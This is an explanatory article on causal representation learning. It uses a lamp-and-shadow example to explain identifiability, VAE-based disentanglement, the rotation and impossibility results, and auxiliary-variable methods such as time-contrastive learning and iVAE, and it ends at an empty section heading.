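# Disentangled Causal Representation Learning: Recovering Causal Factors from Data and from Neural Networks

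## What are causal factors, and what does it mean to recover them?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the hidden variables that produced raw data, such as images, text or gene-expression readings, and the causal relations among those variables. Ordinary causal inference starts with variables that have already been measured. For example, an economist who asks whether schooling raises income already has data on both. A camera records only pixels, and an experiment on a single pixel rarely means anything. The things one could sensibly change, such as the position of an object, are not recorded as separate variables. In the lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) splits the work into two tasks, first learning the variables and then learning the causal graph that connects them.

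*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) set out the field's research programme, though the field's tools come from older work on factor analysis and on separating mixed signals. Researchers face a similar problem with trained neural networks, where they look for a simple causal model that describes the network's computation. Such a model is called a causal abstraction of the network.

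### A lamp and its shadow

Suppose a fixed camera films a lamp that slides along a rail. An object just outside the frame casts a shadow on the floor, and when the lamp moves right, the shadow moves left. The object also sways a little in the draught, so the lamp's position alone does not determine where the shadow falls.

Call the lamp's position z₁ and the shadow's position z₂. These are the latent factors: hidden variables that help produce the data. The learner sees only the image x, a long list of pixel values, and

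x = g(z₁, z₂).

The learner does not know the mixing function g, which contains everything that turns the two positions into pixels (optics, colours, the camera's sensor). An image can contain far more numbers than there are causal variables behind it. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used a similar scene, a swinging pendulum lit from a movable source. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2023) describes each image in that dataset as having 96 × 96 pixels with four channels, or 36,864 numbers, all generated by four causal variables: pendulum angle, light position, shadow length and shadow position.

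Most theorems require g to be invertible. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) assumes that g is smooth with a smooth inverse on the set of possible images, and that the learner knows how many factors there are. In the lamp example, invertibility means that two different arrangements never give the same picture. If the lamp can slide behind a beam, the assumption fails and no method can recover its position from a single image.

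The factors also need a model of their own. A structural causal model (SCM) computes each variable from its direct causes, its "parents", and a private noise term:

z_i = f_i(parents of z_i, u_i).

The noise terms u_i are independent of one another, and the arrows from parents to children form no loops. A simple version for the lamp and shadow is

z₁ = u₁
z₂ = −z₁ + u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph has one arrow, from lamp to shadow. The two positions have a correlation of about −0.71.

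The example needs the swaying object, u₂, because without it the shadow would be an exact function of the lamp, and the scene would have two names for one degree of freedom. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the physical example of a circuit with a resistor. One can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage by Ohm's law, so the four factors have only two degrees of freedom. A learner that returns all four and a learner that returns only temperature and current both describe the circuit correctly, at different levels of detail, and we cannot tell from the representation alone which level is wanted.

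### Hard and soft interventions

An intervention replaces one of the SCM's assignments and leaves the others unchanged. A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it a new value or a new distribution. For example, someone could screen off the real shadow and project a dark patch at a random spot on the floor. The second line of the model then becomes z₂ = v, with v unrelated to the lamp, and the arrow from the lamp to the shadow disappears. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes but need not remove the dependence. Hanging the object at another height could make the shadow move twice as far for the same movement of the lamp. The second line would then become z₂ = −2z₁ + u₂, and the arrow would remain. The distinction doesn't apply to the lamp, because it has no causes in this model.

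Papers classify interventions differently. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a survey, uses "hard" only for setting a variable to a constant, and "perfect" when the arrows into the variable are removed but its new value may be random. *Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) calls every intervention with a random outcome "soft", even one that removes all those arrows. The theorems depend mostly on whether the arrows are removed, so "hard" here means any intervention that removes them, whether the new value is fixed or random.

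A causal arrow from the lamp to the shadow means that moving the lamp moves the shadow, but moving the shadow with the projector doesn't move the lamp. A correlation of −0.71 between them is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which way the arrow points.

### Why look for causal variables at all?

Schölkopf and colleagues argue that causal variables should help a system transfer what it has learned to new settings and reason about actions. They assume that a causal system's mechanisms, meaning the conditional distributions of each variable given its parents, are separate modules, so changing one does not change the rest. In one of their examples, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both countries.

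The lamp example shows this numerically. If the camera moves to a second room with a longer rail, where the variance of the lamp's position is 4 instead of 1, the causal description needs only one change, to the distribution of z₁, because the shadow still falls at −z₁ on average. A system that stored the relation backwards, as a distribution over shadow positions and a rule for guessing the lamp's position from the shadow's, must relearn both. The best guess for the lamp's position changes from −0.5 to −0.8 times the shadow's position, and the distribution of shadow positions changes too.

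From this, Schölkopf and colleagues draw the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis: small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few mechanisms. The example satisfies it only because the second room differs in one respect. A real second room might have a longer rail, a different object and a sloping floor. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Moran and Aragam (2026) still say only that it is "widely believed" that causal models transfer better. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) treats a learned causal representation as a set of measurements whose value for a particular causal task has to be checked. Only experiments can show whether separated factors help with later tasks.

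### Independence, separation and the right graph

Papers in this literature use similar names for three different aims. The first is to find coordinates that are statistically independent. The second is to find coordinates that each track one factor. The third and most ambitious is to find such coordinates together with the correct causal graph. If the true factors are independent, the graph has no arrows and the aims hardly differ, which may be why people confused them for so long. The aims do differ in the lamp and shadow example, because those factors are not independent.

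Suppose one learned coordinate is an invertible function of the lamp's position and another is an invertible function of the shadow's. These coordinates must be dependent, because the lamp's position gives information about the shadow's, and stretching or relabelling the two scales cannot remove that dependence. So in any pair of independent coordinates, at least one must mix the two factors. The noise variables, u₁ = z₁ and u₂ = z₁ + z₂, are one such pair. The first tracks the lamp alone, but the second measures the sway of the object rather than the shadow. Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives, up to scale, 2z₁ + z₂ and z₂, which are also independent. The shadow now has its own coordinate, but the lamp does not.

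Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove a general version in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*. If a model's latent coordinates are independent by design but the data's true factors are not, then under mild smoothness conditions the model can match the data distribution only if its coordinates mix the factors. For example, a model with independent coordinates for lamp and shadow would produce many pictures with both on the left, which the camera seldom records, so it would fit the data worse. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that even full supervision cannot place correlated factors in independent subspaces.

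Two factors can be worth representing separately even if they always move together in the data. Träuble and colleagues give the example of foot length and body height. A single "size" coordinate fits a typical set of photographs well, but it cannot represent a change in one person's foot length at constant height, and it becomes misleading when the mix of ages or sexes changes.

Definitions have moved accordingly. Moran and Aragam note that "disentanglement" used to mean finding independent factors, and that researchers gave this up because independence does not pin the factors down. On their definition, a representation ẑ is disentangled if, after some reordering, each coordinate is an invertible function of exactly one true factor:

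ẑ_σ(k) = h_k(z_k) for every k,

where σ is the reordering. A looser usage also allows blocks of coordinates, each depending on one factor only. Neither version mentions independence.

Neither includes causal arrows, and a disentangled representation does not supply them. Even with the exact values of z₁ and z₂ for a million images, a learner could fit either the model in which the lamp causes the shadow or its reverse, in which z₂ comes first and z₁ = −0.5z₂ plus noise of variance 0.5. Both models give the same joint distribution, but their predictions differ under intervention. If we project the patch at z₂ = 2, the reversed model predicts that the lamp will move to −1 on average, whereas the real lamp stays centred on 0.

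Independent coordinates do worse on this count, since their graph has no arrows. von Kügelgen and colleagues call this the "spurious ICA solution", after independent component analysis, the standard method for finding independent coordinates. One can always write the image as a function of the noise terms instead of the causal variables, and this fits a single dataset just as well. It fails because interventions act on the causal variables. Once the projector makes z₂ independent of z₁, the coordinates z₁ and z₁ + z₂ become correlated, which could never result from a hard intervention on one variable in a graph without arrows.

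### What an identifiability claim asserts

Say a learner does return one coordinate for the lamp and one for the shadow. That is a success for one training run, and it may be luck. Identifiability is a claim about every model that fits. Liang and colleagues define it for pairs of models from some permitted class. Let the two models have mixing functions g and g′, and suppose they produce the same distribution of images in every environment, an environment being a setting in which data arise under one fixed set of mechanisms. The factors are identifiable up to a set S of transformations if this always implies that

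g′⁻¹ ∘ g belongs to S.

The composition renders the first model's factors as an image, then reads the image back with the second model. If S is small, all models that fit agree on nearly everything. If the true process is also in the permitted class, every model that fits must agree with it to the same extent. But a theorem that assumes invertibility, for example, guarantees nothing if the real g is not invertible. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) caution in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that identifiability concerns which structure the evidence allows us to recover, not which entities exist.

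In this general setting, S can never contain only the identity. We can measure the lamp in centimetres, in inches or on some curved scale, and if we adjust g to compensate, the images stay exactly the same. Liang and colleagues prove that interventions of unknown strength do not reduce this freedom. The order of the coordinates is usually arbitrary too, unless the learner knows which variable each intervention targeted. If the claim includes the graph, as it does for von Kügelgen and colleagues, any reordering must keep each arrow between the same variables.

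So results differ in how large a set S they leave. To show the main cases, add a third factor z₃, the colour of the wall, with no causal tie to the lamp or the shadow. (*Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) includes object colour in its rendered scenes for the same purpose.)

| Recovery up to | What may still happen to the factors | A possible result | What one can do with it |
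|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise maps | Reordering, and a separate invertible rescaling of each | (−3z₂, z₁³, z₃) | Change any one factor alone |
| Block-wise maps | Any invertible mixing inside a group, none across groups | (z₁ + z₂², z₁ + z₂ + z₂², z₃) | Change the colour without touching lamp or shadow |
| Linear mixing | Any invertible linear combination of all factors | (z₁ + z₂, z₂ + z₃, z₃ + z₁) | Read off each factor with a linear formula, given labels to fit it |
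| Arbitrary invertible mixing | Anything that loses no information | Any invertible function of all three | Read off each factor with a flexible enough formula, given labels |

The table orders the results from strong to weak, but a stronger result does not always imply a weaker one. Neither the block-wise result nor the linear one implies the other, because the first allows nonlinear mixing within blocks and the second allows linear mixing across them. Element-wise recovery implies recovery up to linear mixing only when the rescalings are linear.

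Block-wise recovery, or block-identifiability, assumes that the factors are partitioned into groups that do not overlap. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe it as weaker than factor-by-factor recovery but often more realistic. If the positions of the lamp and the shadow are in one block, the learner can separate "where things are" from "what colour the wall is", but it cannot determine which position causes the other.

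*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restates a theorem for models that compute output probabilities from learned representations of inputs and outputs. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input, and one of them has sufficiently diverse representations, then an invertible matrix turns one model's input representation into the other's. The theorem only relates the two trained models to each other. Concluding that either model contains the lamp's position as a linear combination of its representation's coordinates requires a further assumption that ties the model to the process behind the data.

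Recovering the factors up to an arbitrary invertible mixing is a very weak standard. The image x is already an invertible function of the lamp, the shadow and the wall colour, so a learner that copied the pixels would meet this standard except for the number of coordinates.

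## Why does fitting the data well not separate the factors?

A model with hidden variables can fit unlimited data perfectly and still fail to recover the latent factors. The most direct way to look for the factors is to train such a model to produce images like the recorded ones, in the hope that if it fits well, its hidden variables will be the factors. Much of the work on disentanglement in the late 2010s took this approach because it needs no labels or interventions.

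### The variational autoencoder

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two neural networks, a decoder and an encoder. The decoder, which corresponds to the mixing function, maps a latent vector z to a distribution over images, p(x|z). The encoder maps each image x to a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent coordinate. These define a normal distribution q(z|x) over the latent vectors that might have produced x. Before it receives an image, the model assumes a prior p(z), under which the coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1.

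Ideally one would choose the networks that give the recorded images the highest log-probability, log p(x). That requires an average over all possible latent vectors, which is usually too expensive to compute, so Kingma and Welling maximise a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction. The training procedure draws a latent vector from the encoder's distribution for an image and checks how probable the decoder makes that same image. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are equal. For a single coordinate it comes to

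½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A coordinate that does not depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, and its penalty is zero. A coordinate that places the lamp at μ = 1 with σ = 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Storing a fact about the image therefore improves the objective only if it improves the reconstruction by more than the penalty it adds, and no part of the objective refers to the true factors.

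### Making the coordinates independent

In *β-VAE* (2017), Higgins, Matthey and colleagues multiplied the KL term by a number β greater than 1. They reasoned that if independent factors generate the images and storing information is heavily penalized, the most efficient code should give each factor its own coordinate. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes the change as a limit on the capacity of the latent code. Reconstructions get worse because the code leaves out fine detail. Without using labels in training, Higgins and colleagues separated azimuth (viewing direction) from lighting in pictures of faces, and found a coordinate for leg style in pictures of chairs. They used β = 20 for the faces, 5 for the chairs and 250 for photographs of celebrities. They had no way to calculate the best β from the images, and proposed choosing it by eye or with a score that needs some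 labels.

Why should a heavier KL term separate anything? Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, answered by splitting the term up. Let q(z) be the distribution of latent vectors over the whole dataset, which one gets by averaging the encoder's output over all images. In the version of Chen and colleagues, the average KL term equals

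I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)).

The first part is the mutual information between image and code, or how much the code reveals about which image it came from. The last part keeps each coordinate's own distribution close to the prior. The middle part is the total correlation,

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)⋯q(z_d)),

which is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. For two jointly normal variables with correlation ρ it equals −½ ln(1 − ρ²). The lamp and its shadow have ρ² = ½, so their total correlation is about 0.35 nats.

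β-VAE puts a heavier weight on all three parts, including the mutual information that a good reconstruction needs. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues put the extra weight on the total correlation alone. They differ mainly in how they estimate it. FactorVAE trains a further network to tell real latent vectors from shuffled ones, in which each coordinate comes from a different image. If the network can tell them apart, the coordinates are dependent, and its output probabilities give an estimate of the total correlation. β-TCVAE avoids the extra network by using a weighted, slightly biased estimate from each small batch of images.

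Chen and colleagues claim that the total correlation term explains β-VAE's success, and in their experiments models with lower total correlation got higher disentanglement scores. Their quantitative tests began with independent factors. The role of the mutual information term is less clear, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still calls it controversial.

Independence is still not sufficient for disentanglement, as Higgins and colleagues acknowledge. Kim and Mnih give the extreme case of an encoder that ignores the image and always returns the prior, so its code has zero total correlation but carries no information about the image. Good reconstruction rules out this encoder, but not one that returns a rotation of the factors.

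### Rotating Gaussian factors

Take the lamp's position z₁ and the shade of the wall z₃, from dark to light, which have no causal tie. Suppose they are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, exactly as the prior assumes. To keep the arithmetic short, replace the camera with two light sensors whose readings are

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₃
x₂ = z₃.

Now rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₃)/√2
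w₂ = (z₁ + z₃)/√2.

Each new variable has variance 1 and their covariance is zero. They are also jointly normal, so they are independent, and the pair (w₁, w₂) has the same distribution as the pair (z₁, z₃). Written in the new variables, the sensor readings are

x₁ = (w₁ + 3w₂)/√2
x₂ = (w₂ − w₁)/√2.

Substituting the definitions of w₁ and w₂ gives back the original readings, so a model built on w produces every pair of readings as often as the true process does. w₁ and w₂ also have zero total correlation. But if we increase w₁ and hold w₂ fixed, the lamp moves right and the wall gets darker.

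If x = Az, where z is a standard normal vector, and R is any rotation matrix, then w = Rz is also standard normal, and x = (ARᵀ)w because RᵀR is the identity. The covariance of the data is AAᵀ in both descriptions, and a normal distribution with mean zero is fully determined by its covariance, so the data can't distinguish A from ARᵀ. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) explains the problem by counting equations and unknowns. Ten signals have 55 distinct variances and covariances, but a ten-by-ten mixing matrix has 100 unknown entries. The 45 missing equations match the 45 angles needed to specify a rotation in ten dimensions.

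In factor analysis, statisticians have known this for decades as the "factor rotation" problem. Researchers who look for causal variables inside a trained neural network face a similar ambiguity when they choose axes for its activations.

### From rotations to nonlinear mixing

If the mixing is linear, the problem comes from the normal distribution. Suppose the two factors are instead uniform between 0 and 1. Then the pairs (z₁, z₃) fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The rotated coordinates are dependent, because one can reach an extreme value only when the other is near its middle. Linear independent component analysis uses such departures from normality to find the right axes.

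But if the mixing is allowed to be nonlinear, the learner can bend the diamond back into a square. For example, an image might have the lamp at 0.9 and the wall shade at 0.5.

1. Pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of cases below that value. The results are always uniform between 0 and 1. Here the factors are uniform already, so the values stay at 0.9 and 0.5.
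2. Pass each result through the inverse of the normal distribution function. The values become 1.28 and 0, and over many images they are independent standard normal variables.
3. Rotate by 45 degrees, as before. Both values are now 0.91, and over many images they are still independent standard normal variables.
4. Undo the second step and then the first. Both values end at about 0.82, and over many images the pair is uniform on the square again.

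The whole procedure is a function f that has an inverse and preserves the distribution of the factors. If the lamp moves from 0.9 to 0.5 while the wall stays the same, both new coordinates fall from 0.82 to 0.5. The rival model replaces the true mixing function g with g ∘ f⁻¹, which undoes f and then draws the image as before. The rival therefore produces the same images with the same frequencies.

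Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the general theorem this way. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions f that leave the distribution of the factors unchanged and satisfy

∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere.

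The condition means that every new coordinate depends on every true factor, so the new coordinates are completely entangled. In higher dimensions, the proof replaces the 45-degree rotation with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries. A method that finds the true factors from images alone would return the same answer if the rival model had generated the images, and that answer would then be wrong. *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models* (2019) applies the same construction to the total correlation penalty, which does not distinguish the mixed factors from the true ones because both have zero total correlation.

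Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) gave an older, more drastic argument, which *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) recounts. For any two random variables, they construct a function of both that is independent of the first. One such function is the probability, given the first variable, that the second is no larger than its observed value. For continuous variables, this probability is uniformly distributed whatever value the first variable takes, so it is independent of the first variable. For the lamp and its shadow, the construction gives the two independent pairs already described, up to rescaling. We could equally start from the brightness of a single pixel and call it an independent factor.

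The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers arbitrary generative models, but real data may have structure that a method can use, so the task may still be possible in practice. They conclude that a method needs an inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency towards some solutions over others, and that the dataset has to suit that bias, or the method will produce the wrong solution.

### What more than 12,000 training runs found

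To test whether existing methods had suitable biases, Locatello and colleagues trained six of them: β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE (which loosens the limit on the code's capacity during training) and two versions of DIP-VAE (which push the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity). They used four existing image sets (dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D) and three harder variants of dSprites, one of which puts the shapes on patches of Munch's *The Scream*. They ran each method on each image set at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) per strength, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent coordinates.

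As the penalty grew, the coordinates of latent vectors sampled from the encoder generally became less correlated, as intended. But researchers normally use the encoder's mean μ as the representation, and for most methods the coordinates of the mean became more correlated. Encoder noise can hide such a correlation. Suppose the means of two coordinates have a correlation of 0.9 but account for only a tenth of each coordinate's variance, with independent noise accounting for the rest. The sampled coordinates then have a correlation of only 0.09.

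The choice among six published methods explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average over the experiments. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% to the random seed, so the seed mattered about as much as the method. In many cases, a run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength scored higher than a run with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

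Choosing the best of 50 trained models, which would reduce the role of chance, requires the true factors, because the scores used to rank the models compare their coordinates with those factors. Someone who already has the true factors doesn't need an unsupervised method. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested whether the reconstruction error, the KL term, the lower bound or the estimated total correlation, none of which needs labels, could be used instead. They found no clear pattern linking any of them to disentanglement. One would expect this from the theorem, since an entangled model can fit the images just as well.

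They also tried choosing the method and penalty strength on one dataset, where labels exist, and reusing them on another. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset chosen at random, and to 54.9%, barely above chance, when the score changed too. Even good settings don't show which seeds will give good results.

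The study found no reliable sign that models with higher scores need fewer labelled examples for a later task. Locatello and colleagues treat this result with caution because few of their models were well disentangled. Their longer follow-up, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation may count as disentangled by one score but not by another.

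These methods date from 2018 and were tested on small, mostly synthetic images, and a different architecture might have done better. But the true factors in every dataset varied independently, which made them easier to separate.

### Training on correlated factors

When the factors are independent, the correct model and rotated versions of it fit the data equally well. When the factors are correlated, the correct model fits worse than an entangled one if its prior treats the coordinates as independent, as the theorem of Träuble and colleagues implies. A model that gives the lamp and the shadow a coordinate each fits worse by at least the total correlation of the true factors, which is 0.35 nats per image. Over 10,000 images that adds up to about 3,500 nats in favour of an entangled model, and more data of the same kind widens the gap. A total correlation penalty widens it further, because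 it penalises the correct coordinates but not a suitable mixture of the two.

Träuble and colleagues tested this on 4,260 models, 2,880 of which used the same six unsupervised methods. They changed how often pairs of factor values occurred together in the training images so that, for example, large objects in Shapes3D appeared mostly at large viewing angles. When the correlation was strong, the models typically learned one coordinate along the line of correlation, which changed size and angle together, and a second across it. This is roughly the 45-degree rotation again, except that it now fits the data better than the separate factors do.

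An entanglement score is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the code. For object size and viewing angle, it was 0.38 at the strongest correlation, 0.13 at the weakest and 0.08 with no correlation, while other pairs of factors stayed near 0.09. The effect was smaller on other datasets. On MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm pictures, the score rose only from 0.16 to 0.20. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, showed no clear trend, so a researcher who relied on them could have missed the problem.

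The entangled models had not lost the information. Träuble and colleagues examined one closely and found that it could reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. It placed them where a straight-line extension of the training pattern would put them. Only the axes were wrong, and a few labels could correct them. A linear regression fitted to 100 labelled images cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17. The linear correction failed in some other cases, such as when one factor was a colour with no natural order. Training on pairs of images that differ in a single factor also worked, often perfectly, but such pairs provide extra information that unsupervised methods do without.

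### Can architecture and data choose the right axes?

Defenders of unsupervised methods can reply that the theorem allows any mixing function, but a real network is more likely to learn some functions than others, and real images are not arbitrary. The rival mixing function g ∘ f⁻¹ may be much more complicated than g, and a network of limited size may never learn it. An early version of the β-VAE work, *Early Visual Concept Learning* (2016), listed continuity of the data as one of the conditions for learning separate factors.

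One well-understood bias of this kind is that VAEs tend towards the directions that principal component analysis would find. As Träuble and colleagues recount, Rolinek and colleagues showed in 2019 that this happens because the model uses normal distributions with diagonal covariance, so the encoder represents uncertainty about each coordinate separately. In the linear case with a small, equal amount of noise on each sensor, that representation is exact only if the coordinates change the readings in perpendicular directions. All rotations give the images the same probability, but they do not all give the same lower bound, so training favours certain axes.

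Whether those are the right axes depends on the data. In the sensor example, moving the lamp changes the readings in the direction (2, 0), and changing the wall's shade moves them in the direction (1, 1). These directions are not perpendicular. The bound is highest for a different pair of coordinates,

0.85z₁ + 0.53z₃ and −0.53z₁ + 0.85z₃,

so the bias leads to the wrong answer by a rotation of about 32 degrees. If the first sensor responded to the lamp alone, with x₁ = 2z₁, the same bias would select the lamp and the wall correctly. A learner who has only the readings cannot tell which of the two situations it is in.

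The reply shows that a model can separate the factors without labels, and that such success need not be an accident. It also explains how β-VAE could find lighting and azimuth in pictures of faces even though the theorem holds. It does not show that the biases of these networks are strong enough or correct in general. In the 12,600 runs, the architecture and training procedure stayed fixed, and changing only the seed still changed the scores a great deal.

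Anyone who claims to recover factors from images alone must therefore name the assumption that rules out the rotated alternatives and argue that the data satisfy it. Moran and Aragam describe two ways to supply such an assumption: restricting the form of the model or obtaining richer data from different environments.

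## What extra information makes factors recoverable without interventions?

Suppose the same camera films the lamp's position z₁ and the wall's shade z₃ in two rooms. In both rooms, the two factors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The lamp's position has variance 1 in both rooms, but the wall's shade has variance 1 in the first room and 4 in the second. As before, data from the first room alone cannot rule out the 45-degree rotation to w₁ = (z₁ − z₃)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₃)/√2.

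The covariance of w₁ and w₂ is half the difference between the variances of z₁ and z₃, which gives 0 in the first room and −1.5 in the second. A rival model that treats w₁ and w₂ as independent therefore fits the first room but not the second. For a rotation by any angle θ, the covariance in the second room is −1.5 sin 2θ. This is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90°, and those rotations at most swap the factors and flip their signs.

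Here the learner needed to know which room each image came from, but it needed no labels for the factors. The room is an auxiliary variable, written u (without a subscript, to distinguish it from the noise terms u₁ and u₂). Time segments and class labels can also serve as auxiliary variables. The change in the wall's shade could also be called an intervention, which is a useful way to view it when factors cause one another.

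### Density ratios between environments

The covariance test deals with rotations, but a camera is not linear, and the rival models that defeat unsupervised methods bend the space of factors as well as rotating it. Suppose x = g(z) for some complicated invertible g. The density of an image is then the density of its factors times a correction for how much g stretches space at that point. The correction is the same in both rooms, because the camera is the same, so it cancels when we compare them:

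log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = ⅜z₃² − ln 2.

A learner who can estimate the left-hand side from images therefore gets the square of the wall's shade, whatever g is.

The argument is this simple because only one variance changed. If the second room had variances (4, 9), the ratio would be a weighted sum of z₁² and z₃², which isn't enough to determine both squares. A nonlinear rival remains possible in that case. The ratio is constant along ellipses in the plane of the two factors, and we can slide every point along its ellipse, at suitable speeds, without changing the distribution in either room. A third room with different variances gives a second weighted sum, and the two sums together determine both squares.

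In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) built a three-step method on this idea for time series in which properties of the hidden sources, such as their variance, change over time.

1. Cut the recording into segments and label every data point with the number of its segment.
2. Train a neural network to guess the segment from a single data point. The last hidden layer, h(x), feeds a linear classifier.
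3. Throw the classifier away and apply linear independent component analysis to h(x).

The second step works because the best possible classifier computes the log-density ratios between segments, up to constants, and its outputs are linear in h(x). For normal sources that change only in variance, the true ratios are linear in the squares of the sources. So h(x) must equal the squares up to an invertible matrix, provided the variances of different sources change independently enough across segments that the matrix of changes has rank n for n sources. Squares are not normally distributed, so linear ICA can remove the invertible matrix. In principle one can also recover the signs, because an invertible g sends positive and negative values to separate regions, though Hyvärinen and Morioka concede that their way of doing this may be very hard to implement.

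The method was tested on 306-channel magnetoencephalography recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic activity, from nine volunteers. The network trained only on recordings of people at rest. Its features then helped a simple classifier tell whether the same people, in other sessions, were resting or were hearing, seeing or feeling a stimulus. The features worked better than those of the other methods tested, and networks with three or more layers did better than a linear one. Nobody knows the true sources of the recorded brain activity, so the test shows that the features were useful but not whether they matched those sources.

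### The identifiable VAE

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, put the same information into a variational autoencoder. Their iVAE replaces the fixed prior p(z) with one that depends on the auxiliary variable,

p(z|u) = p(z₁|u) p(z₂|u) ⋯ p(z_n|u).

The factors are independent once we know u, but each may have a different distribution for each value of u. The theorem assumes that the mixing function gives different images for different factors and that each p(z_i|u) belongs to an exponential family, a class of distributions described by a fixed set of k statistics. If only the variance of a normal factor changes, the statistic is z² and k = 1. If the mean changes too, the statistics are z and z², and k = 2. The theorem then requires

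nk + 1 distinct values of u,

with changes in the parameters that are linearly independent. Two factors need three rooms if only the variances change and five if the means change as well. The pair of rooms at the start of this section falls short of that, so the theorem guarantees nothing there, even though every rotation fails.

The theorem first guarantees recovery of the statistics up to an invertible linear mixing. Under further smoothness conditions, the mixing reduces to a reordering, which gives element-wise recovery, if k is at least 2, or if k = 1 and the statistic is not monotonic (such as z², which falls and then rises).

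More rooms don't help, however, if the factors are normal and only their means change. Suppose the lamp and wall factors have means (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) in three rooms, with variance 1 throughout. After a 45-degree rotation, the coordinates are still independent with variance 1 in every room, and only their means can change. A model that treats the rotated coordinates as the factors fits the data equally well. So a dataset can include many visibly different environments and still not determine the axes.

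In their main simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues generated five factors over 40 segments of 1,000 samples each and mixed them with a neural network. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average correlation between the true factors and the learned coordinates matched to them. iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE all failed to find the factors. The data met the theorem's conditions by construction, so the experiment tests whether training can reach the solution predicted by the theory. This is worth testing because the guarantee for the trained model depends on strong assumptions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists as an infinitely flexible generator, an encoder family that contains the true posterior, infinite data and a global optimum. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew their claim that the theorem covers discrete observations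 after finding an error in the proof.

### What a good fit across environments leaves open

Some of these conditions can be partly checked from the data. If a classifier can't guess the environment better than chance, the environments do not differ, so the method has no variation between them to use. One can also count the values of u and inspect the fitted priors to see whether their parameters change in enough independent ways.

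The two other assumptions that matter most are that the mixing function is the same in every environment and that the factors are independent given u. If there are more environments than the theorem needs, a model that satisfies both assumptions may be unable to fit all the environments at once, which would be a sign that an assumption might be false. But a perfect fit does not show that the assumptions are true. Suppose, in the lamp and shadow example, that the rooms differ in how far the lamp travels and how strong the draught is. The shadow's position depends on the lamp's in every room, so the two positions are not independent given the room. The noise terms u₁ and u₂ are, and their variances change between rooms, so a model that uses them as its factors fits every room perfectly. iVAE would then return the lamp's position and the sway of the object, and the shadow would have no coordinate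 of its own.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, show when factors can be recovered even if they affect one another within an environment. They assume a linear causal model with normal noise, in which an observed variable changes both the noise and the strength of the causal effects. They recover the factors up to order and scale if, among other things, there is a reference condition in which the causal effects vanish. In the lamp example, that would be a room where moving the lamp does not move the shadow. If some factors have no such condition, only partial recovery is possible. A learner who sees only images can't confirm that a given room is the reference, so identifying it requires knowledge of the setting.

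*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) restates results on nonlinear ICA, iVAE and causal representation learning in one framework based on the log-density ratio between values of an observed attribute. Any two models that agree on the observed environments must have the same ratios, up to a change of latent coordinates. The remaining step is to find which changes of coordinates the model class allows.

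### Linear mixing with non-normal factors

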